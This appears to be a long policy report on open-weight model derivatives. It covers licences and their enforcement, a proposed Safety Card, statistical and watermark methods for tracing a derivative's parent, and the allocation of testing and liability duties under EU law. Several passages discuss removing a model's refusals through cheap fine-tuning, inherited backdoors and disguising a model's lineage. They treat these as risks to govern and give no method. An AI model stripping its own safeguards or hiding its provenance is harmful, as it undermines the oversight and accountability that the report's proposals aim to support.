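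Moonshot's terms for Kimi are mainly commercial. Willison (2026) quotes the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, under which a product built on the model or a derivative must display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The stricter licence for Kimi K3, published with the weights in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Interconnected calls this limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

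TechInformed adds that K3's licence permits modification and again requires large products to show the brand. Someone who removes K3's refusals and keeps the result private needs neither the branding nor a separate agreement with Moonshot, because those conditions don't apply to purely internal use.

A licence can also forbid distillation. One MiniMax licence bans using the licensed model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using Claude in much the same way.

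Free and open-source models are exempt from some duties in the EU, but these terms can disqualify a model. The European Commission does not accept a licence as open-source if it has user thresholds or requires separate commercial agreements. It does allow reasonable restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. Developers can therefore add safety terms without necessarily losing the exemption, but they would lose it with the commercial terms in the Llama 4 and K3 licences.

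### Licences that change along the chain

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent models and derivatives and found that they differed in 15 per cent of pairs, or about 48,000. They then ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of the changes. Custom and restrictive licences were mostly at the top, and 84 per cent of the changes were from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. Derivatives of models under the Gemma terms most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions.

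Suppose Alder's licence forbids medical use without a doctor's supervision, and Medway mistakenly labels Alder-Clinic as Apache 2.0. Medway can't give away rights it never had, so the new label does not cancel Northgate's terms. But the hobbyist and the start-up would see only the Apache label. They could break Northgate's terms unknowingly, and Northgate would struggle to show that they had agreed to them.

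Models labelled with a permissive licence often lack the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues audited 4,077 models with an MIT, Apache or BSD label, all used in public software projects. About 96 per cent lacked the full licence text, and only 3 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the 16,408 software projects they checked, 74 per cent had both. They argue that without these documents a user may have no valid permission and could face a copyright claim.

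That seems unlikely to trouble many people, because a developer who publicly labelled a model as free to use would find it awkward to sue someone who relied on the label. The loss of information matters more. Even when a model came with complete documents, only 6 per cent of the projects that used it kept its copyright notice. The start-up's customers could have learned from such a notice whose model they were relying on.

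### Whether anyone enforces the terms

No publicly reported court case appears to have enforced a model licence's use restrictions against the maker of a derivative. Chae and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a case would succeed:

- Copyright may not protect weights any more than it protects machine-written answers. A licence based on copyright would then have little force.
- A use policy can still work as a contract, but American courts are sceptical of terms that a user never had to accept and could find only by following a link.
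- Some policies conflict with the licence. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without such limits. The model cards don't mention the policy.
- A developer has no practical way to watch what people do with downloaded weights.

Jewitt and colleagues' warning is also weaker if nobody owns copyright in the weights, because a missing licence text then couldn't expose a user to a copyright claim over them. Claims over code or training data would remain possible. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences, so the risk from a missing licence text depends largely on whether they treat weights like software.

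Licences may still influence large companies, which have lawyers and visible products. A cloud platform that sells access to K3 is easy for Moonshot to find and has good reason to sign an agreement. An anonymous hobbyist has much less reason to worry, and someone planning a crime has none. The terms are therefore more effective for commercial conditions than for preventing deliberate misuse.

### The proposed Safety Card

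Chae and colleagues conclude that model cards, use policies and licences are each incomplete and often contradict one another. They propose a standard use policy, a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with that policy attached, and a new document called a Safety Card. The revised licence would state whether people may train other models on a model's outputs.

The Safety Card focuses on where a model's behaviour came from. The developer lists the base model, any merging or further training, and any models that influenced the new one without sharing weights, for example by generating training data, acting as a teacher or grading answers. The developer also describes the safety training and reports how the finished model responds to harmful requests, including indirect ones and role-play. Benchmark scores are optional.

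The card would state that its results apply only to the version tested, and anyone who fine-tunes, merges or distils the model would have to update or replace the card. The template recommends at least spot-checking important safety behaviour after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor. That would have given Medway a reason to check Alder-Clinic's refusals, and the hobbyist could not simply have copied Northgate's results onto Alder-Blend's page.

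One objection to compulsory disclosure is that it often costs a lot and informs nobody, as with privacy notices that people don't read. Chae and colleagues reply that developers are more expert readers than ordinary consumers, and that voluntary documents may prevent stricter laws. This reply is convincing for a hospital's technical staff choosing a model, but less so for a hobbyist, who would have to fill in dozens of boxes, many about training that somebody else did. A hub could reduce the work by filling in the parent model's details automatically.

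Another objection is that developers would be reporting on themselves. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. They argue that selective reporting becomes harder when the card, use policy and licence have to agree. That would catch contradictions between the documents, but not a test that all three leave out.

Some researchers may fear that more paperwork and use restrictions will discourage open work. The proposal's response is that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and that disclosure by itself forbids nothing. That is a fair response for the card, but the revised licence is a bigger step because it would restrict the use of models that people can now use for any purpose.

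Enforcement is the hardest problem, and the proposal relies mostly on hubs and their users for it. Hubs could make people acknowledge safety information before downloading, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures do not depend on whether copyright covers model weights. But someone would still have to check the model cards, and a hub that gains thousands of models a day could check only a small share by hand.

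## Tracing a derivative back to its source

A Safety Card is only useful if it names the right parent. Most models on Hugging Face have no parent recorded, and a company that passes off another firm's model as its own won't say so. Researchers can often work out a model's parentage without its maker's help, and Casper and colleagues list tracing among five kinds of technical safeguard for open-weight models. The method depends on whether researchers have the weights, can only send the model text, or suspect that it learned from another model's answers.

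### With both sets of weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative keeps traces of the random weights its parent started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a statistical test on these traces. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so if two models started from different random weights, the tenth unit in one has no particular reason to resemble the tenth unit in the other. In a parent and its fine-tune, units in the same position are usually very alike.

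The test pairs each unit in one model with a close match in the other, then checks how well the pairing preserves the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the number of places between unit i and its match. If a layer had only five units and the pairing swapped the last two, the sum would be 2 and r would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible pairings score at least that high, so unrelated models would reach that score about 4 per cent of the time. This probability is the p-value. With thousands of units, the p-value of a near-perfect match is practically zero. The same calculation works on activations, the values the units produce as the model reads text.

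Zhu and colleagues tried both versions of the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The tests can therefore still identify a model's source after further training on the scale of the EU's one-third threshold.

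Similar training data did not cause false matches in the tests. The team trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and ran four tests at four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual when running 16 tests.

The main tests assume that both models have the same design and that nobody has disguised either one. A more robust test doesn't need those assumptions. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with one. It also identified the layers that Meta reused from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

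### Quantised copies and merges

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of models' weights in about two minutes per model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. On 13 derivatives with well-documented parents, the tool ranked the right parent first every time, and it raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

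That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if the pairs were independent, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent would make no errors on 107 of them about one time in twenty. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) makes the same calculation for its own method and finds that testing ten models without an error rules out only false-alarm rates above about 26 per cent.

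The tool can also estimate which models went into a merge and in what shares. In the earlier example, one weight was 0.50 in Alder, 0.54 in Alder-Clinic, 0.48 in the fiction-writing model and 0.51 in the merge. Equal shares of the two fine-tunes would produce that weight, but so would a quarter of Alder-Clinic and three quarters of Alder. Usually only one combination fits well across half a million weights. Monarch-7B's maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

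The tool needs the right list of candidates, though. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed another model's grandparents but left out its true parent, the tool attributed 44 per cent of the model to one grandparent. It also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose maker had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Pruning, which removes parts of a model, can also make weight comparisons fail. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares models' attention patterns, which govern how much each token draws on the others. Its similarity scores for pruned models stayed at 0.9879 or above.

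A similarity score means little without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until somebody compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models.

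Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models by tracking how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer. Models of different sizes from one developer's series scored higher than unrelated models, but lower than models with a shared base. A fairly high score on a measure like this may therefore reflect a shared training recipe rather than a shared base.

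### With only queries

Outsiders can't download the model behind the start-up's patient app, but they may be able to send it text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model and a possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They repeat this with control models that are certainly not the parent. A standard test then compares the two rates of agreement:

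z = (a − c) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

Here a is the suspect's agreement with the possible parent, c is its agreement with a control, m is the average of the two, and T is the number of prompts. If a is 55 per cent and c is 45 per cent over 1,000 prompts, z is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a value that high about four times in a million. If a is only 46 per cent, z is about 0.4 and the result is not evidence of a link. The possible parent has to pass this test against every control, and the p-values required get lower as the number of controls grows.

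This method was tested on two collections with over 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs. Its main weakness is that two developers who use similar data can end up with similar models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models can behave more alike than a parent and its real derivative.

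Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that two models share. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the possible parent confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. They then ask the suspected derivative the same questions, with the options in several orders. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B kept its parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10, about as many as guessing would give.

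Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The related models included fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantised copies and distilled models. Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4 per cent, but much of that gap came from differences in the models' prompt formats. When every model received plain text, the best older method found 81.6 per cent and the new one 89.8 per cent.

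Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that rules out similar data as the explanation. Models memorize text slightly better if it appeared late in training. If a developer shuffled its data at random, only a model that descends from that training run should predict the later examples systematically better. The team tested over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. But the test requires the order of the training data, which few developers publish. The team suggests disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

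A developer can also train a secret mark of ownership into a model before release, but some kinds of mark are much more durable than others. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one older kind, while the paper's own kind stayed almost fully recognisable under four merging methods.

### Adapters for image models

An online service that produces illegal images may be running a well-known open model or someone's altered version of it, and the service might blame the original developer. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a test that needs only images from the service.

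The auditor requests 1,000 images from the service with one prompt. Software estimates the intrinsic dimension around each image, roughly the number of independent ways in which similar images differ. The spread of these estimates is the model's signature. The auditor compares it with 2,000 signatures from the original model, and treats the service's model as different only if at most one of the 2,000 is as far from the original's typical signature as the service's signature is.

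The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the original, five adapters trained on food photos, Pokémon, paintings, chest X-rays and satellite images, and five unrelated models. The test distinguished the original from its adapters with a score of 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing, and failed only on the food adapter. For this task, the auditor needs an example of the suspicious output to write a suitable prompt.

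Telling adapters from unrelated models was harder, and the test scored 0.855. It misclassified the satellite adapter as unrelated and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has overlapping training data, as related. Some older methods did better on this task, but they had labelled examples of the unrelated models. Adapters were also harder to identify when the service applied them at greater strength. The test identified one of two fully fine-tuned models.

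A low p-value is evidence that two models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference. The researchers also treat a high p-value as a sign that the models are related, which is how Stable Diffusion 2.1 came to be counted as related. The error rates are rough because they come from only five adapters and five unrelated models.

### Watermarks that students inherit

Comparing weights does not reveal a teacher. DeepSeek's small reasoning models would match the Qwen and Llama models they started from, not R1.

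The owner of a closed model can prepare for this by watermarking its text. In the basic method that Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the token's ordinary probability. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent, and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4. The values are 0.81 and 0.16, so the first token wins. If the first token's probability were only 10 per cent and the second's 90, the values would be 0.35 and 0.36, and the second would win. Averaged over possible keys, each token still appears as often as it normally would.

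Anyone with the key can recompute the number R for each token in a text and add up the values of −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so 1,000 tokens should score about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. A score of 1,200 would be very strong evidence of the watermark. A student model trained on enough marked text picks up a slight preference for the same token choices, so its own text carries a faint version of the watermark.

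In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) looked for this mark in 1,200 student models trained on a larger model's maths reasoning. They compared each student's text with teacher text marked with the real key and with decoy keys. For each text, they calculated how training on it would change a small third model, then removed the changes that text from unmarked models would also cause. If the real key matches the student better than any of 999 decoys does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

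| Tokens that determine the mark | Students found by the new test | Students found by the older test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

*At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.*

Quantisation, pruning and later reinforcement learning left the mark detectable. Further training on unmarked text can make it harder to detect from the student's answers alone, though it remains in the weights. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) aims for a detectable mark in nearly every student, and these results fall well short of that. The false-positive rate also needs checking on students of unmarked teachers. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), such students were flagged as marked slightly more often than the intended 1 per cent, so the paper recommends including them when setting the threshold.

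Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. The watermarking began too late to settle the accusations about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, or about earlier campaigns.

### Style and mistaken names

Without a watermark, an investigator can compare writing style, vocabulary and meaning. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests how well such features identify the model that wrote a text. For a pair that included Claude Sonnet 4, a combination of features identified the correct model 83 per cent of the time. For closely related Llama models, many results were between 55 and 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Identifying which model wrote a text is also easier than proving distillation, because two models can write alike after learning from the same web pages.

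When another developer's model calls itself Claude, that is even weaker evidence of distillation, because the model may have learned the name from web pages. Suppose 30 per cent of models distilled from Claude make this mistake and 10 per cent of other models do. The mistake would then only triple the odds that a model was distilled from Claude. A model giving its correct name is also little evidence against distillation, since a developer can easily train a model to give that name or supply it in a standing instruction.

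### False alarms at scale

Even a test that works well in the laboratory can lead to mostly false accusations. Suppose Northgate runs a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate on 100,000 models that have nothing to do with Alder. It will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If the hub also holds 500 real derivatives and the test finds 88 per cent of them, it will correctly flag another 440. Fewer than a third of the roughly 1,440 flagged models would descend from Alder.

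A stricter threshold of 10⁻⁸ would falsely flag only about one in 100 million unrelated models, and Kuditipudi and colleagues reached p-values that low for most of their fine-tunes. Adding a second test helps less if similar training data causes false alarms in both. Northgate could also avoid most of the problem by testing only models it already has some reason to suspect.

A hub is in a better position to trace models because it holds their weights. At two minutes per model, checking the roughly 3,500 models that reach Hugging Face each day would take about five computers running around the clock. But the checks would identify a parent only if it were in the reference database, and Bin Adil and Aamir's database covers 37 base models.

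### What a match proves

A match is evidence that two models share a lineage, but it often doesn't show which model, if either, came from the other. Two fine-tunes of Alder, for example, will match each other although neither came from the other. Investigators need release dates or training records to establish which model came first. A failed match doesn't prove independence, because heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can hide a connection.

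Even when a match is certain, it does not show who changed the model or whether they had permission. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2 70B, but this does not establish whether Mistral complied with Meta's licence. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement, since a false accusation can do legal and reputational harm.

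Knowing which model a derivative came from also reveals little about how dangerous it is. A copy of Alder with its refusals removed and a copy with extra safety training could match the original equally well. If Northgate discovered a backdoor in Alder, tracing would help it find the models that might have inherited the backdoor, but someone would still have to test each one.

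## Proposals to divide duties between original developers and modifiers

Tracing can show that Alder-Blend descends from Alder, but not who should have tested it. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several ways to divide that duty, which differ largely because they rest on different grounds for holding someone responsible.

### Grounds for responsibility

The most obvious reason to give a party a duty is that it caused the change. Medway's fine-tuning weakened Alder's refusals, so Medway should find that out and deal with it. But Northgate put any dangerous knowledge into Alder, and it could also foresee the problem. Although Northgate had never heard of Medway, since the 2023 experiments any developer can expect that somebody will fine-tune its model and weaken its refusals.

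Duties could be assigned to whoever controls the weights. That is clear for closed models, which have one owner, but less clear for open models, because everyone who downloads one controls a copy. Duties could also be assigned to whoever earns money from a model, because they can pay for tests and damages.

Economic theories of accident law favour the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Hacker and Holweg use this idea to defend duties on original developers, since one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand further down. That is convincing for expert tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is less convincing for refusals, because any modification can change them and a basic check is cheap. Suppose Medway gives Alder-Clinic the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, and each answer is 500 tokens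 long. At two operations per weight for each token, that takes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 330 × 500 = 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP,

or about 1/18,000 of the compute in Medway's fine-tuning run. Grading the answers with another model would add to this, but not by much.

| Ground | Alder-Blend in the patient app | A customer's fine-tune on a closed model's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the change | The hobbyist, and Medway earlier | The customer |
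| Could foresee it | Northgate, in general terms | The owner and the customer |
| Controls the weights | The start-up, for the copy it runs | The owner |
| Can check refusals most cheaply | The hobbyist or the start-up | The owner |
| Can test for dangerous knowledge most cheaply | Northgate | The owner |
| Profits | The start-up | The owner and the customer |

Most of the grounds for assigning responsibility point to the owner when a model is offered as a closed service, but they point to different parties when its weights are open, so a rule based on any single ground will leave a gap.

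### Duties on the original developer

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made the original developer answer for most modified copies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that such duties would build on work that several developers already do. Some limit how much customers can fine-tune, some experiment with changes that might raise risk, and some leave a buffer in their capability assessments. For example, if a model scores 60 on a dangerous skill and its developer expects fine-tuning to add up to 10 points, the developer would treat the score as 70.

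Williams and colleagues also explain why this isn't enough. Many of the possible duties would be impractical for open models, and even the owner of a closed model can't predict every risky change or catch all covert fine-tuning. A regulator with power only over original developers might be unable to intervene when a modifier makes a model too dangerous. A developer could also try to shift responsibility by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. The clause that Illinois dropped from its bill would have addressed this by shifting responsibility only to an "unaffiliated person".

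The most serious drawback of making developers answer for other people's changes is that they may forbid all changes, including useful ones. A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Northgate would have to fine-tune Alder as an attacker might, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model, but it would not have to track every copy afterwards. Even this could be too expensive for a university releasing a small model. It would be reasonable to require the full test only for models that are nearly as capable as the best open ones, or more capable, because fine-tuning those could let attackers do things they can't already do.

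### Duties on the modifier

Under recital 109 of the AI Act, modifiers should answer only for what they changed. This is fair, and modifiers know their own data and purposes best. The rule works well for paperwork, but testing is harder to divide because fine-tuning alters how the whole model behaves, so a modifier can't test its changes separately from the original model.

A duty on every modifier would also create a lot of work. Wei and colleagues counted about 514,000 fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face in February 2026. If each took one working day to test and document, the total would be more than 2,300 working years. Many of these derivatives are probably experiments or coursework that hardly anyone downloads. A duty that began only when someone sold a derivative, built it into a product or gained many users for it would exempt most of the people who made them. It would also exempt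 someone who published a dangerous model to a small audience, so it would need to cover anyone who deliberately removed safeguards, however few users they had.

### Hacker and Holweg's shared compliance

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which the original developer tests its model with standard benchmarks and documents the results. The modifier runs the same tests on the modified model, adds tests for the setting where people will use it, and compares the results. The original developer is responsible for faults that appear in both models, and the modifier is responsible for those that appear only in the modified one.

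In one example, a company uses its own past records to turn a general model into a chatbot that decides who can get car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model discriminates in the same way, the company can recover any damages it has to pay from the original developer. If not, the company's records are probably the cause.

The comparison needs enough requests to be reliable. If Alder gives harmful answers to 3 of 330 requests and Alder-Clinic to 7, chance could easily explain the difference, but it almost certainly couldn't if Alder-Clinic gave harmful answers to 20. A small test could therefore miss a doubling of harmful answers.

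The scheme would replace the present choice between giving modifiers all of a provider's duties and giving them none. A modifier that made a substantial change would have to carry out a risk assessment proportionate to the change before release. One that made a minor change would have to think through the likely consequences and keep records. Small firms could use templates and codes of conduct, but they would be as liable for harm as anyone else.

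Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary repository where original developers deposit unmodified copies of their models. If a developer had not deposited a copy, courts could presume that a fault came from the original model until the developer showed otherwise, for example by giving evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. This presumption would need a new law and would matter most for closed models, whose owners can replace or withdraw them before anyone investigates a complaint.

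The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on cooperation, and Northgate has little reason to help a hobbyist it has never met. This is less of a problem with open weights, because the hobbyist can download Alder and run both sets of tests. Northgate would only need to publish its questions. That is fine for tests of refusals, but publishing detailed questions about biological weapons could be dangerous. Everyone in a chain would also have to compare their model with Alder itself. If the hobbyist compared Alder-Blend only with Alder-Clinic, the comparison would not show the damage Medway had done.

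### A change of behaviour or purpose as the trigger

Duties could also depend on how much a model's behaviour has changed, as in the tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, or on what people use it for. Under the AI Act, a change of purpose can already create new duties for AI systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot system to rank job applicants and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it makes no technical changes.

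A trigger based on a change of purpose suits the start-up, which knows that its users will be patients. It does not cover someone who removes Alder's refusals and publishes the result as a general assistant, because the purpose stays the same. It can also apply too widely. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers, such as staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs but still choose candidates themselves.

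Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in June 2026. It mostly concerns high-risk AI systems, and the series it belongs to had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It recommends that the EU's AI Office and lawmakers

- define when a change affects a high-risk system's compliance, with lists of changes that do and don't count;
- define when a change of purpose is significant, and leave routine updates alone;
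- explain how the rules apply to general-purpose systems and agents, which have no initial assessment to compare a change with;
- mark the boundary between testing or internal use and placing a product on the market;
- specify what companies along the chain must tell one another and what help the original provider owes;
- use shared terms consistently across the AI Act and sector laws, and coordinate enforcement.

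The recommendation on information would fill a gap in the Act, which, as Schnurr reads it, does not directly require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. If the change makes the modifier a new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid much of this work by adding a sentence to its terms. Suppliers of components have a separate duty with no such exception, and it is unclear how the two duties interact.

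Schnurr also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial change, while acknowledging that it would add to companies' burdens. The check would suit a single company that keeps good records, but nobody has records of the whole chain for Alder-Blend.

In another of his examples, a hospital has four linked AI systems. The maker of one improves its risk scores for elderly patients. A second system, which raises alarms based on those scores, then performs worse even though nobody has changed it. The start-up could have the same problem if it swapped Alder-Blend for a newer version, so it would need to retest the whole app, not only the model.

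### Hubs and public institutes as testers

Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the Digital Services Act to companies that host AI models. These duties might include some moderation, public reports and ways to flag harm. A rule requiring large hubs to test popular derivatives would go further, but nobody seems to have worked one out in detail.

A hub is well placed to test models because it has the weights, can see which models are popular, and doesn't need to know who uploaded them. It could run a refusal check on every derivative with more than, say, 10,000 downloads and show the result on the model's page. But a hub facing penalties might delete doubtful models instead of testing them, including ones that researchers need for studying how safeguards fail. A duty to label models would create less pressure to delete than a duty to keep dangerous ones off the site. Determined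 attackers could still get models elsewhere, but the start-up would see from the label that Alder-Blend had lost its refusals.

Hubs are poorly placed to test whether models can help with weapons. Public institutes are better at this, and British and American institutes published tests of Kimi K3's hacking abilities a week after its release. Institutes can test only a few models and can't recall weights, but they wouldn't need to test every uncensored copy. Removing refusals hardly changes what a model knows, so one thorough test of a leading open model with its safeguards removed would be a good guide to most of its uncensored copies. The institutes would need to retest only after a modifier had added substantial new training, and they would be more useful if developers gave them access before release.

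### Layered governance instead of restricted access

In an April 2026 paper on the open-weight paradox, Gomes argues that restricting access to open models can make the risks worse. If governments offer no supervised alternative, people move to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to monitor. Countries without much computing power also become more dependent on a few companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have AI chips. For the rest, adapting an existing open model is often the only realistic way to have their own.

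That dependence counts against any duty that discourages open release. The evidence that restrictions lead people to evade them in secret is weaker. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools, but neither example shows what would have happened if Northgate had kept Alder closed.

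Gomes would combine hardware controls, software safeguards, public institutions and legal liability instead of relying on restrictions, because none of the four covers every threat. The hardware controls start with three rules: chips would sign a record of each training run above a compute threshold, the most capable models would run only on registered installations, and hardware would periodically check in with an authority.

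Gomes accepts that older chips without these controls would stay in use for years and that governments could abuse the controls for surveillance or to punish opponents. The proposed protections include requiring several parties to approve any restriction, keeping logs that independent auditors can inspect, and letting the rules expire unless governments renew them.

A more basic problem for derivatives is that a record of large training runs would miss the removal of refusals, the same flaw Gomes criticises in the EU's compute test. It would also be hard to tie the most capable models to registered installations while letting anyone download them. The proposal is more useful for tracking large training runs than for deciding who tests Alder-Clinic.

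### Liability for harm

Having to pay damages can give a company a reason to test a model, even though liability does not require testing. Suppose a firm has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an injury that costs €2 million. Its expected loss is €2,000 a year. A €500 test that halves the risk cuts this by €1,000, so it is worth buying. A firm with only €50,000 to lose has an expected loss of €50 and would save €25, so it has no financial reason to buy the test unless it is insured.

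The main EU law is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date lawmakers corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve other countries had drafts. A model released before the start date stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification after that date may bring it under the new ones (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

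Injured people have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. Other laws cover discrimination and false accusations. According to Hacker and Holweg, liability for discrimination doesn't depend on fault either, but someone who sues over a false accusation usually has to prove fault.

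The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the text from shortly before signature, confirm that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. They list AI systems as an example but exclude pure information, such as e-books and bare source code. Hacker and Holweg read the directive as covering AI models, although a court might still have to decide whether a file of weights is software or information. The patient app is plainly software, and the start-up is liable for any defective components it builds into the app.

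**Substantial modification.** Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The directive takes its test for "substantial" from product-safety law. If that law has no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee; and
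- it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk.

Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer under liability law too. They designed this proposal to go with their own risk-based test. If it were combined with the Commission's one-third rule, liability law would also miss modifications that use too little compute to meet that threshold, and Medway's weakening of the refusals would not make it a manufacturer.

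Medway could become the manufacturer under the two-part test. But if Northgate's risk assessment had foreseen that fine-tuning would weaken the refusals, the change might not count as substantial, in which case Medway would not become the manufacturer under the test. Oddly, a careful original developer could therefore keep more of the liability than a careless one. Medway would probably count as a manufacturer anyway, because the term includes anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name.

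A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is hard to prove when all of the model's weights have changed, though a test in which the original model, Alder, gave the same harmful answer would help. Alder's developer, Northgate, has a similar defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released Alder.

Northgate's position is less certain if it "authorises or consents to" the modification, because the change then falls within its control. The owner of a closed fine-tuning service authorises the changes its customers make. A licence that lets anyone modify a model might also count as consent, which would expose Northgate to claims over other people's derivatives. Courts may resist that reading, since under the recitals merely making it possible to connect other products is not consent.

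The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The hobbyist is therefore exempt, but the start-up that put Alder-Blend into a commercial app is liable for its defects. A company's free release can still count as commercial, for example if users must provide personal data in exchange. Developers whose licences restrict use may also not qualify for the exemption, because the recitals describe open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and pass on.

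A court must also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The patient would not have to reconstruct how three parties had changed Alder. Disclaimers, such as a line in a model card telling users to proceed at their own risk, don't limit what a company owes an injured person. But a small company, including a modifier, that supplies a model as a component can agree with its business customer that the customer won't reclaim damages from it.

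### Three cases

The table applies the proposals to three derivatives. In the first, someone spends a few dollars removing Alder's refusals and publishes the result. In the second, an anonymous user merges two fine-tunes of Alder without naming them. In the third, a firm outside the EU trains its own model on a closed model's answers and offers it to European customers. Each cell shows who would assess the risk, what they would have available to do it, and what would happen if they didn't assess it.

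| Proposal | Cheap removal of safeguards | Anonymous merge | Distillation by a firm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer answers | Northgate, from a worst-case test before release; a regulator could penalise it | Northgate, but tests of Alder reveal little about the merge; same penalty | The firm, as developer of its own model; the closed model's owner never sees the student |
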